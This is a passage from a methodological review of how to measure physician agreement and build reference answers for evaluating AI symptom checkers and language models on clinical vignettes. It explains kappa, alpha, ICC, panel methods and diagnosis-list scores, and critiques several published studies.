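If three of five physicians say "same day" for the calf case and two say "emergency", the proportion of pairs who agree is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 40%. Most pairs therefore disagree, even though a majority of physicians chose "same day". The average of this proportion over all cases is *p*ₒ. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the sum of the squares of the categories' overall shares. Both values then go into the general formula.

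With more than two raters, "percent agreement" can also mean the share of cases on which everyone agreed. When Zec and colleagues' three evaluators classified who was randomized in each trial, all three agreed on 84% of the trials, while the average pair agreed on 89%. A study needs to state which figure it reports.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same case, weighting each case by its number of ratings. *D*ₑ is the average distance between any two ratings in the study, regardless of case. The distance between two specialties is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The distance between two numerical grades is their squared difference. Alpha is as sensitive to lopsided answers as kappa, and is also 0.05 in set A.

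Alpha's main advantage is that it works when some ratings are missing, provided each case has at least two. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared it with Fleiss' kappa on simulated ratings. The two hardly differed on complete data. When the researchers deleted half the ratings at random in three scenarios, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value, while Fleiss' kappa, which has to discard every case with a missing rating, was off by more than 20%. Real missing ratings are rarely random, since physicians tend to skip the cases they find hard, and alpha cannot correct for that.

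### Numerical grades

When physicians grade answers from 1 to 5, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the grades that comes from real differences between the answers. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark divide the variation into three parts: differences between the answers (*A*), differences in how strict the raters are (*R*), and everything else, including one rater's particular dislike of one answer (*E*). Each part is a variance, the square of a standard deviation.

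ICC for one rater = *A* / (*A* + *R* + *E*)

ICC for the average of *k* raters = *A* / [*A* + (*R* + *E*)/*k*]

If *A* is 0.6, *R* is 0.1 and *E* is 0.3, the ICC is 0.60 for one rater and 0.88 for the average of five. Averaging cancels much of the raters' individual error but does not make the raters agree more with each other. Similarly, in *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, where four reviewers scored medical guidelines, the ICC was 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of all four.

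The right version depends on how the study uses the grades. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise reporting the average version only if the average will be the actual basis of assessment. If each answer receives a grade from just one physician, the single-rater version applies. A reader who has only the average version can convert it:

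ICC for one rater = ICCₖ / [*k* − (*k* − 1) × ICCₖ]

These formulas measure absolute agreement. Another version, called consistency, leaves out *R* and gives 0.67 for one rater in the example instead of 0.60. Consistency is enough when every rater grades every answer and only the ranking of the systems matters, because a strict physician then lowers all the grades equally. If different physicians grade different answers, it is misleading, since one system may happen to get the stricter physicians.

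Researchers must also decide whether to treat the raters as a sample of a wider group of physicians or as the only ones of interest. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that treating them as the only ones of interest is seldom if ever appropriate. Researchers who want to know how physicians in general would grade an AI's answers must treat the raters as a sample.

### Two lists of three diagnoses

Two physicians who each list three diagnoses may agree in part, which a yes-or-no measure cannot show. A simple solution is to count the shared conditions:

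overlap = number of conditions on both lists / 3

For the calf case, suppose one physician lists deep vein thrombosis, cellulitis and muscle strain, and a second lists deep vein thrombosis, a ruptured Baker's cyst (a fluid-filled swelling behind the knee) and cellulitis. They share two of three conditions, so the overlap is 0.67. Some researchers prefer the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared conditions by the number of different conditions named, giving 2/4, or 0.50.

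Neither measure accounts for the order of the conditions. To include it, researchers can calculate the overlap for the first condition, the first two and all three, then average the results. For these lists the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.67) / 3, or 0.72. If the second physician had put the cyst first, cellulitis second and thrombosis third, the simple overlap would still be 0.67, but the average would fall to (0 + 0.5 + 0.67) / 3, or 0.39.

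Physicians rarely agree by chance when they write diagnoses in their own words, because there are thousands of possible diagnoses. Chance agreement is more common when they choose from a short list. For example, two random selections of three from ten conditions have an average overlap of 0.30. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to raters who may each choose several categories. Before any of these calculations, someone must decide which differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing.

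| Answer | Two raters | Three or more raters | Report alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match or no match | Cohen's kappa and AC1 | Fleiss' kappa and AC1 | Separate agreement on matches and non-matches |
| Ordered urgency levels | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha with larger distances for larger gaps | Number of disagreements of each size |
| Unordered specialties | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | The specialties that raters confused |
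| Numerical grades | ICC for one rater | ICC for one rater, plus the average version if the study uses averages | The spread of the grades |
| Top-three lists | Overlap, with or without order | Average overlap over all pairs | Overlap expected by chance |

Krippendorff's alpha can replace Fleiss' kappa in the table when ratings are missing. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more measures, which should support the same conclusion. When they don't, as in set A, the reason is usually clear from the counts.

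### Three studies from 2026

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether five AI models had answered 200 medical exam-style questions correctly. The physicians, all co-authors of the paper, worked independently and could see a reference answer. Averaged across the 45 pairs of physicians and the five models, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.61.

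When nearly all of a model's answers are wrong, two physicians rating them can often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was rarely right, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was slightly lower for the small model, at 0.62 against 0.66. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 71% for the small model and 50% for the larger one.

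The researchers left out every pair of ratings in which either physician had abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers in the easiest group of questions and 13.7% in the hardest, so the calculation omits some of the cases on which physicians would probably have disagreed most. Alpha was only 0.21 for the physicians' ratings of how difficult each question was.

Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine. Agreement rose to 88.3%, and kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.71, because a majority cancels out individual errors. Anyone who compares an AI with a panel's majority should therefore use 0.71 as the human benchmark. An AI with a kappa of 0.65 against the majority would be slightly worse than a physician, but would look better if compared with 0.61.

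Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, attribute a low kappa to the kappa paradox, but their figures contradict this. To test an AI system that interviews patients, they built a simulated patient who describes symptoms vaguely. Three physicians read 41 dialogues and judged whether this simulator or an older one replied more realistically, or whether the two were comparable. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06. They report this value "despite substantial raw agreement", but the three pairs of physicians agreed on only 34.1%, 41.5% and 29.3% of the dialogues. Choosing at random among the three options would produce 33% agreement.

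AC1, which isn't affected by the paradox, was 0.06, so the physicians really did agree at about chance level. The paper also reports that two of the three physicians agreed in 70% of cases, but three people choosing at random among three options would do so in 78%.

One of the physicians, a specialist in digestive diseases, had rated 22 of the dialogues comparable, mostly because they fell outside that specialty. On the other 19, average agreement was 58% and AC1 was 0.48. This is only weak evidence for Won and colleagues' view that the physicians agreed more on familiar topics, because the researchers chose the 19 dialogues based on that physician's ratings, and removing every dialogue the physician rated comparable also removes many disagreements.

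The ICC has a weakness similar to kappa's because it depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In the earlier example, *A* was 0.6 and the ICC for one rater was 0.60. If the same raters made the same errors on answers whose quality had half the standard deviation, *A* would be 0.15 and the ICC would be 0.27.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) probably encountered this effect in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*. Five senior specialists graded reports that 16 AI models and 60 doctors had written on 60 real cases, without knowing who had written each report. The table gives the ICC for the average of the five specialists' grades.

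| Graded item | AI answers | Doctors' answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.957 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| Treatment principle | 0.922 | 0.712 | 0.894 |
| Prescription | 0.903 | 0.668 | 0.870 |
| Dosage | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Instructions for use | 0.645 | 0.643 | 0.748 |

The specialists may have found the AI reports easier to grade, perhaps because their style was more uniform. But the AI group also mixed very good models with very bad ones. One specialised model gave the same diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, while the leading general-purpose models outscored the doctors in almost every case. If the specialists' errors were equally large for both groups, the gaps in the first three rows would imply that the standard deviation of answer quality was about 2.2 times as large for the AI group as for the doctors, which is plausible with such a mixture of models.

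The last row gives the best evidence that the spread of scores affects the ICC. On instructions for use, the ICC is higher for all answers together than for either group alone. The graders and their grades were the same, but several AI models scored more than a point above the doctors on this item, so combining the groups widened the spread. Xie and colleagues do not report the variances, so it is unclear how much of the difference in the other rows has the same cause.

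These figures are also lower when converted to a single rater. For doctors' prescriptions, an ICC of 0.668 for the average of five specialists corresponds to 0.29 for one, so grades from only one of these specialists would have been very unreliable.

### Confidence intervals

Agreement coefficients also need confidence intervals, which researchers usually calculate by bootstrapping. Philipp and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from their 200, allowing repeats, and kept all ten physicians' ratings of each question together. They recalculated the coefficients, repeated the process 1,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the small Gemma model, kappa was 0.62, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.71. The larger model's interval was 0.60 to 0.71, so the difference in kappa could easily be due to chance.

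In Zapf and colleagues' simulations, the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa gave confidence intervals that missed the true value too often, even with 1,000 cases. Krippendorff's bootstrap procedure, which breaks up the ratings of each case, gave intervals that typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time instead of 95%. A bootstrap that redraws whole cases worked well for both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, especially with 200 cases.

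In set B of the invented example, kappa is 0.72, with an interval from about 0.58 to 0.86. In set A, the estimate depends on a handful of rejected lists. If the two physicians had both rejected one of the 14 lists they disagreed on, kappa would have risen from 0.05 to 0.16. Zec and colleagues report an interval from −1 to 1, the entire possible range of kappa, for the equally lopsided question of who was randomized.

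A confidence interval calculated by resampling cases does not account for variation between physicians, as Philipp and colleagues acknowledge. The interval for Doctorina's lead over the Polish physicians has the same limitation.

### What "substantial" means

Many papers describe kappa using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977: 0 to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. The interval for set B, from 0.58 to 0.86, covers three of these labels.

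The choice of coefficient can change the label too. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would count as substantial. Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply that scale to AC1. Koo and Li use a different scale for the ICC, on which 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, so 0.70 is moderate for an ICC but substantial for a kappa. They apply their scale to the confidence interval instead of the estimate. A protocol should name the coefficient in advance, because researchers who choose it after seeing the data can often choose the label as well.

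No label can establish whether the agreement is good enough for a particular purpose. A kappa of 0.60 for urgency may be acceptable if physicians differ only over whether a patient should come today or tomorrow. The same kappa is alarming if, as in the second column of the urgency example, two physicians disagree about whether to call an ambulance or advise bed rest for 30 patients in 100.

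## Panels that write the reference answers

Reference panels are usually small. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 studies, published up to May 2012, in which panels had decided patients' final diagnoses. Among the studies that gave panel size, 46% used two members and 29% used three, and the largest panel had nine. Only 36% of the 81 studies explained how the panel handled disagreements, although the method can change the diagnosis.

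### From several opinions to one answer

Suppose three physicians judge the urgency of the calf case. Physician A chooses emergency, while B and C choose same day.

| Method | Reference answer | What readers cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | Emergency from A, same day from B or C | Whether other physicians would agree |
| Majority vote | Same day | That one physician in three chose emergency |
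| Two physicians, plus a third if they disagree | Same day | A's opinion, if B and C go first |
| Discussion to consensus | Whatever the group settles on | Who changed their mind, and why |
| Highest level anyone chose | Emergency | That most of the panel chose a lower level |

Having one physician write the reference answers costs the least, but that physician's habits become the standard, and an AI system that happens to share them gets a high score.

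If each physician is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of five 94%. The benefit is smaller in practice because physicians tend to err on the same vignettes. Researchers also need a rule for cases without a majority. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts rated exam questions separately and without discussion, to keep their judgments independent, and the researchers took the lower score whenever all three differed. For urgency levels, researchers can always take the middle of three votes.

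Calling in a third physician only when the first two disagree saves time, but nobody checks the cases where the first two made the same mistake. If the first two agree on 70% of cases, the third also decides the other 30%, which are probably the hardest. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of patients who had fainted, accepted a diagnosis if the treating physician and the research physician had both made it and it matched the diagnosis after a year of follow-up. Three outside specialists reviewed the remaining cases, voting separately first and meeting in person only to discuss those the votes didn't settle.

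Using the highest urgency level that any physician chose protects patients, but the result depends on panel size. If each physician has a 10% chance of calling a routine case an emergency, the chance that at least one of three will do so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten physicians, it is 65%. A larger panel would therefore label more routine cases as emergencies, and more of the AI's answers would count as undertriage.

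### What happens in the discussion

Discussion can correct mistakes, such as when one physician has overlooked a line in the vignette, but it can also produce agreement without making anyone surer of the answer. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies of multidimensional syndromes* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014), three experts assessed the records of 11 patients from a Dutch memory clinic. Each expert first judged alone how severe the patient's condition was, what had caused it, and how it had developed over two years. The experts then met to discuss the cases they disagreed on. A facilitator made sure that everyone could speak, and there was no time limit.

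Average agreement rose from 52% before the meeting to 94% after it, while the experts' average confidence stayed at 85%. One expert thought the members had not participated equally in the discussion. Some of the agreement also came from the scoring, because the researchers counted a diagnosis of mixed Alzheimer's and vascular disease as either disease to make consensus easier.

The experts agreed on 70% of answers when they saw only the information from each patient's first visit. After they saw two years of follow-up, their confidence rose from 76% to 85%, but their agreement fell to 52%. With only 11 patients, this could be chance. However, agreement fell most on whether the patient had declined, and the experts spent part of the meeting discussing how much decline should count. A clearer definition of decline at the start might have prevented many of these disagreements.

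High agreement after a meeting is therefore weak evidence that the reference answers are reliable. A better test is whether a second panel would reach the same answers. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the passage between the ear and the throat, divided six experts into two panels and had both assess the same 20 patients. Researchers whose panels discuss cases should also publish each physician's first answer, so readers can see which cases were difficult.

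### The 139 cases from the Royal College of General Practitioners

El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022), in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes …?*, compared the answers of two groups of British general practitioners (GPs). A roundtable of experienced GPs from the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote 139 vignettes across 18 areas of medicine. Most described adults under 65 with a new problem and no long-term illness. For each vignette, the roundtable listed three diagnoses in order of likelihood and chose one urgency level: self-care, primary care or urgent care.

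Three outside GPs then received the vignettes without these answers. Working separately, each gave up to three diagnoses and an urgency level. Their first diagnoses matched the roundtable's in 52%, 58% and 53% of cases. The last column of the table shows the results expected if each GP's matches were unrelated to the others'.

| Outside GPs who matched the roundtable's first diagnosis | Share of cases | Expected if unrelated |
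|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.4% | 16% |
| Two | 25.9% | 41% |
| One | 14.4% | 34% |
| None | 27.3% | 9% |

The GPs tended to succeed and fail on the same vignettes. In 38 of the 139 cases, none of them put the roundtable's diagnosis first, which suggests a problem with those vignettes rather than with the physicians. El-Osta and colleagues explain that the writer of a vignette builds a story around a chosen disease, but a physician who is given only the story may find that it fits several. The disagreement was often only about order, as each GP included the roundtable's first choice among their three diagnoses in about 80% of cases.

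The outside GPs agreed with the roundtable on urgency in 36.4% of the self-care cases, 58.8% of the primary care cases and 68.8% of the emergencies. They disagreed partly because the roundtable had based urgency on the most likely diagnosis, while the outside GPs had to base it on the most serious diagnosis they listed. The three outside GPs also differed widely from each other, even though they had the same instruction. One sent 83 of the 139 patients to urgent care and the other two sent 45 and 38, compared with 32 for the roundtable.

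The figures for urgency are also hard to reconcile. The percentages for the three levels imply overall agreement of about 58%, yet El-Osta and colleagues give 74%. They also report a higher kappa for self-care than for the other two levels, although self-care has the lowest percentage.

### How the two sets of answers were merged

El-Osta and colleagues combined the roundtable's list and the three GPs' lists, up to 12 diagnoses per case, and ranked the conditions by how often they appeared. If several conditions appeared only once, they were ranked in the roundtable's order. This method doesn't account for how likely each physician thought a condition was. If three of the four lists for the calf case had deep vein thrombosis first and all four had cellulitis third, cellulitis would be the first reference diagnosis.

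The merged standard based urgency on the most serious diagnosis on the list, however unlikely. El-Osta and colleagues give the example of a patient whose possible diagnoses are indigestion, inflamed rib cartilage and a heart attack, in that order. The reference answer is urgent care because a heart attack is possible.

A 2021 preprint of the study tested three symptom checkers against both standards. Its scores are now out of date, but the change in ranking is still relevant.

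| App | Correct urgency advice, roundtable's answers | Correct urgency advice, merged answers | People whose entries counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthily | 43.3% | 61.9% | 4 |
| Ada | 61.2% | 42.4% | 1 |
| Babylon | 57.6% | 45.3% | 1 |

Healthily went from last place to first. In the preprint, the researchers explained that Healthily, like the merged standard, based its advice on the most serious possibility, while Ada and Babylon used the most likely one. Healthily's maker funded the study, but the researchers state that the funding was unconditional and that the company had no role in the design or analysis. Planning for the worst case is a reasonable principle for medical advice, but researchers should choose such a rule before they see any scores and explain which products it is likely to favour.

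The comparison was also uneven because a single person entered the cases into Ada and Babylon. Meczner and colleagues' results for different testers suggest that one tester's misreadings could have shifted Ada's and Babylon's scores by several points.

The 2022 journal version reports results only for Healthily, and its tables give reason to doubt the preprint's explanation. They list Healthily as giving no urgency advice in 127 of 556 runs under the roundtable's standard, but in only 14 under the merged standard. The app's output can't depend on which reference answers the researchers use, so they must have counted the missing advice differently or made an error. Accuracy rises from 43% to 62% across all runs, but only from 56% to 63% among the runs with advice.

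The merged standard also contains only 34 urgent cases, two more than the roundtable's. Always following the most serious possibility should probably have produced many more, since one GP who followed the same principle found 83. The preprint's reversal is therefore a good reason to test an AI against more than one set of reference answers, but not a reliable measure of the severity rule's effect. Outsiders cannot recalculate the scores because, according to the article, no data are available.

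Another figure that needs correcting is El-Osta and colleagues' claim that 28.6% of Healthily's advice was unsafe, their word for undertriage. They added the unsafe rates for primary care runs (4.3%) and urgent runs (24.3%), which are percentages of different totals. The counts in the same article give 48 unsafe recommendations in 556 runs, or 8.6%.

El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for comparing symptom checkers, because a different panel could always give different answers, and they recommend studies with real patients. But physicians also disagree about how urgently a real patient needed care. An easier improvement is to publish each symptom checker's score under each panel's answers and its score on the cases where the panels agreed.

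### Cases taken from real patients

Researchers can start with what patients write instead of inventing a case to fit a disease. For *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024), Kopka, Napierala and colleagues collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They set quotas for 14 symptom groups, based on what people typically enter into symptom checkers, and drew posts at random until they had 45 cases.

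The researchers rejected posts that needed a photograph, gave laboratory values, or described a problem that a professional had already seen. They corrected typing errors and added metric units but otherwise left the patients' words unchanged. Two licensed physicians separately rated the urgency of each case and then discussed their disagreements.

The researchers compared results on these cases with results on Semigran and colleagues' 45 vignettes from 2015. The last row of the table shows calculated results for a system that gives everyone the same advice.

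| | Correct on the 2015 vignettes | Correct on the patients' posts |
|---|---|---|
| People without medical training | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| 12 symptom checkers | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| Five language models from 2023 | 57.8% | 67.6% |
| Always answering "non-emergency" | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The published results imply that the new set contains 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases, whereas the 2015 set has 15 of each. This difference explains almost all of the language models' improvement. If their accuracy at each urgency level had stayed the same as on the 2015 vignettes, the new mix would have raised their score to 67%. They recognised only 6% of the self-care cases, and did hardly better overall than a system that sends every patient to a doctor within a few days. Reporting each urgency level separately is therefore even more important when the mix of cases is realistic.

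The mix explains only about 3 of the symptom checkers' 19 points. The patients' wording may explain some of the rest, but the results on the older vignettes date from 2020, and the apps may have improved since. Kopka and colleagues also counted an app as correct if either of the two people entering the case got the right advice. In the ranking, Drugs.com fell from first to seventh and Ada from second to sixth, while NHS 111 rose from eighth to tie for first.

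The main weakness of the new set is that it contains only two emergencies. This may be realistic, since people with crushing chest pain probably don't stop to write a forum post, but two cases are too few to judge an AI's safety in emergencies. Researchers could add a set of emergencies and report its results separately. Kopka and colleagues recommend drawing new cases for each purpose, partly because language models may have seen published vignettes and their answers during training.

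### What SCARF recommends

Kopka and Feufel's Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), published in January 2026, combines these methods into a procedure with a checklist. Researchers first define the decision they want to study and the people who face it, then sample real cases from that situation, for which SCARF recommends the RepVig method. Two panels of physicians should then rate the cases independently and resolve any disagreement through discussion. SCARF cites El-Osta and colleagues for this advice, but in that study the outside GPs answered separately and the researchers merged their diagnoses by counting, so it provides less support for discussion between two panels than the citation suggests.

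SCARF also recommends trying the vignettes on some symptom checkers and removing those that measure performance poorly. It uses two statistics from the theory of exams:

- Item difficulty is the share of systems that solve a case, so a value of zero means that none did.
- Item-total correlation shows whether the systems that solve a case also tend to do well on the others. It is negative if weak systems solve the case and strong ones fail.

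SCARF would remove cases with a correlation of zero or less. It may also remove cases that no system solves, unless they are clinically plausible and physicians can solve them. This exception is essential for keeping the cases that expose a failure common to all the systems. A negative correlation can mean that the reference answer is wrong or that the best systems share a blind spot, so the case should go back to the physicians before anyone deletes it.

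Kopka and Feufel tried the method on the 45 forum cases in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (2024). For symptom checkers, six cases had a negative correlation. The researchers then kept the cases with the highest correlations in each symptom group, which reduced the set by 40% and left only one emergency. The apps' overall accuracy on the shorter set correlated almost perfectly with their accuracy on the full one (0.995). However, a high correlation was likely because the shorter set was part of the full one and came from the same data.

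The method did not work for language models. Nine cases were too hard for all five models, and only six cases had a positive correlation, so the researchers kept the full set. With so few models giving such similar answers, there was little variation to analyze. Researchers testing a few current models may have the same difficulty.

SCARF sets a minimum of 45 vignettes. Kopka and Feufel choose this number because one person can prepare and enter that many in a reasonable time, and they acknowledge there is no evidence on the best size. They would prefer researchers to calculate the number their study needs. With 45 cases, the margin of error is about 13 points, which is too wide to separate most competing systems.

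SCARF treats urgency advice as the main outcome, and Kopka and Feufel say that testing diagnoses may require more. The framework has no procedure for deciding whether a diagnosis matches the reference answer, so researchers who follow it still need their own rule. For instance, they need to decide how to score an AI that answers the calf case with "pulmonary embolism", a clot that has already reached the lungs.

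## Scoring a ranked list of diagnoses

The top-one, top-three and top-five scores (M1, M3 and M5) are the shares of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first one, three or five conditions listed. For the calf case, the AI listed muscle strain, deep vein thrombosis and cellulitis, so it scores 0 on M1 and 1 on M3 and M5.

Other scores compare the whole list with a reference list. Suppose the panel for the calf case lists deep vein thrombosis, a ruptured Baker's cyst and cellulitis, in that order. It leaves out muscle strain because the vignette mentions no injury.

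- Recall is the share of the reference conditions that the AI listed. It listed two of the three, so recall is 0.67.
- Precision is the share of the AI's conditions that are on the reference list. This is also two of three, or 0.67.
- F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two values, so a very long list with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18.

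None of these three takes account of order. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure borrowed from research on search engines, does. Hammoud and colleagues give the last condition on the reference list a relevance of 1, the one above it 2, and so on. In the calf case thrombosis has a relevance of 3, the cyst 2, cellulitis 1 and anything else 0. *Avey vs Infermedica An Accuracy Study*, a company's comparison of two symptom checkers, gives the formula for adding these up:

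DCG = Σ (2^relevance − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

The AI's list scores 0 for muscle strain in first place, 7/1.585 for thrombosis in second and 1/2 for cellulitis in third, or 4.92 in total. A perfect list would score 7 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 9.39. NDCG is the list's score divided by the perfect score, 4.92/9.39 = 0.52.

The table applies all seven scores to the AI's list and to three other possible answers.

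| List for the calf case | M1 | M3 | M5 | Recall | Precision | F1 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain; deep vein thrombosis; cellulitis | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Gout; shin splints; deep vein thrombosis | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Muscle strain; cellulitis; ruptured Baker's cyst; deep vein thrombosis; gout | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

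The five-item list fails on M3 because thrombosis comes fourth, yet it beats the AI's original list on recall, F1 and NDCG.

### What a top-three score ignores

The first three lists in the table have the same top-three score because M3 gives no extra credit for putting thrombosis first, although few physicians would consider the lists equally good. A simple remedy is to give the correct diagnosis 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 otherwise, as *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies* did in 2025. The average of these points is the sum of the top-one, top-two and top-three scores, so readers can calculate it from any paper that reports all three.

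M3 also doesn't penalise irrelevant entries such as gout and shin splints, which could worry the patient or lead to needless tests. Precision does, but it also penalises reasonable conditions that the panel didn't think of. If the panel had added muscle strain to the end of its list, the AI's precision would have risen from 0.67 to 1.

The most serious gap is that none of the seven scores properly accounts for dangerous omissions. For example, another patient with a swollen calf might have a reference diagnosis of muscle strain after a game of tennis. An AI that lists strain, cramp and bruising gets a perfect M1 and M3 but omits a blood clot, which a physician would want to rule out. Recall penalizes this omission no more than that of a harmless condition. NDCG barely penalizes it, because reference lists usually rank conditions by likelihood and the clot would be near the bottom. A panel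 could instead mark the conditions that a safe list must contain, and the study could report how often the AI included all of them.

Who ranks first can also depend on which score is used. In Hammoud and colleagues' study, the Avey app scored much higher than three physicians on M3. The study gives the following averages for the other scores.

| | Avey | Three physicians |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 67.5% | 61.2% |
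| Recall | 72.9% | 46.6% |
| Precision | 43.7% | 69.5% |
| F1 | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| NDCG | 76.6% | 61.2% |

List length explains much of this pattern. For a single case, recall divided by precision equals the length of the answer divided by the length of the reference list. This is only approximate for averages, but it suggests that Avey's lists were about 1.7 times as long as the reference lists and the physicians' about 0.7 times as long. A longer list includes more of the reference conditions but also more irrelevant ones. The near tie on F1 therefore doesn't mean the app and the physicians gave similar answers.

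### Deciding what counts as a match

Before calculating a score, someone has to decide whether two differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing. This is easy for synonyms but harder for broader terms and related diseases. Hammoud and colleagues accepted both of the harder types, and a generous rule like this can raise a score considerably.

Other researchers use ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which groups conditions into categories, related categories into blocks, and blocks into broad chapters. The table shows how three rules would score answers to the calf case.

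| Answer | Same condition in any wording | Hammoud and colleagues' rule | Same ICD-10 chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in a deep leg vein | Match | Match | Match |
| Disease of the veins | No match | Match | Match |
| Pulmonary embolism | No match | Probably a match | Match |
| Heart attack | No match | No match | Match |
| Cellulitis | No match | No match | No match |

The chapter rule is too loose for judging a diagnosis, since it would count a heart attack as a correct answer for a swollen calf. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, a 2024 study of models that are now obsolete, found that GPT-4's accuracy on 104 difficult cases was 31.7% when its answers had to match the diagnosis and 71.2% when they only had to fall in the right chapter.

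Some scoring methods compromise by giving partial credit. *H-DDx* (2025) converts each diagnosis to an ICD-10 code, adds the broader groups to which the code belongs, and calculates F1 on the enlarged sets, so an answer in the right block but the wrong category earns some credit. *MTDiag* (2026) similarly distinguishes wrong answers from those that are only too general, such as a heart attack without the affected artery. It also suggests treating a match with one of the patient's secondary diagnoses as a near miss.

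But codes don't always reflect how physicians think about diseases. Pulmonary embolism is often a complication of deep vein thrombosis, and physicians regard the two as forms of the same illness. ICD-10 puts them in different blocks of the circulatory chapter and puts heart attacks in a third. A score based only on shared groups would treat pulmonary embolism and a heart attack as equally close to deep vein thrombosis.

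*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both exact and approximate top-*k* accuracy, where *k* is the number of diagnoses counted. An answer is approximately right if it has a broader version of the correct code, if it is on a list of accepted alternatives, or if a computed score for similarity in meaning exceeds 0.8. Counting accepted alternatives greatly changes what is being measured. In the calf case, an AI that suggested only cellulitis would be approximately right because cellulitis is on the panel's list. Pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which have similar names but need different treatment, may also pass the similarity threshold.

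Physicians can grade how close a list comes to the right diagnosis. The rating form in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* has five levels. The lowest is for a list with nothing related to the probable diagnosis, and the highest is for a list that includes it. The three between are for lists with something related but unhelpful, something closely related that might have helped, and something very close but not exact. In the calf case, pulmonary embolism would probably be rated closely related or very close. It is the wrong diagnosis because the woman has no breathlessness or chest pain, but a doctor who suspected it would probably also look for a clot in the leg. Researchers should decide how to count near misses before seeing the answers, and report the score with and without them.

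### Eight apps and seven GPs

In *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions*, Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues (2020) compared eight symptom checkers with seven licensed British GPs on 200 vignettes. A separate panel of physicians decided whether the suggested conditions matched the correct diagnosis. The scores are outdated because the apps date from late 2019, but few later studies have handled matching as carefully.

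An experienced GP and two GPs employed by Ada Health, which makes one of the apps, prepared the vignettes. They based 64 on transcripts of calls to NHS Direct, a British telephone advice service, and wrote the other 136 themselves. Three outside physicians, each with more than 20 years' experience, then revised the cases and set the main diagnosis and the other reference conditions by majority. A different panel set the urgency levels.

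The seven GPs assessed the vignettes in telephone consultations and could give a main diagnosis and up to five others. Eight other physicians each entered 50 randomly assigned vignettes into four randomly assigned apps, so every app received every vignette once.

The researchers automatically accepted any answer identical to the reference. They sent all other answers to the matching panel without saying which app or GP had given them. The panellists used their own clinical judgment, supported by written criteria, and a tie-breaker settled disagreements. Hiding the source works better here than for long answers, because a disease name gives few clues to who suggested it. But the article doesn't report how often the panellists disagreed, so readers can't tell how much the scores depend on the panel's judgment.

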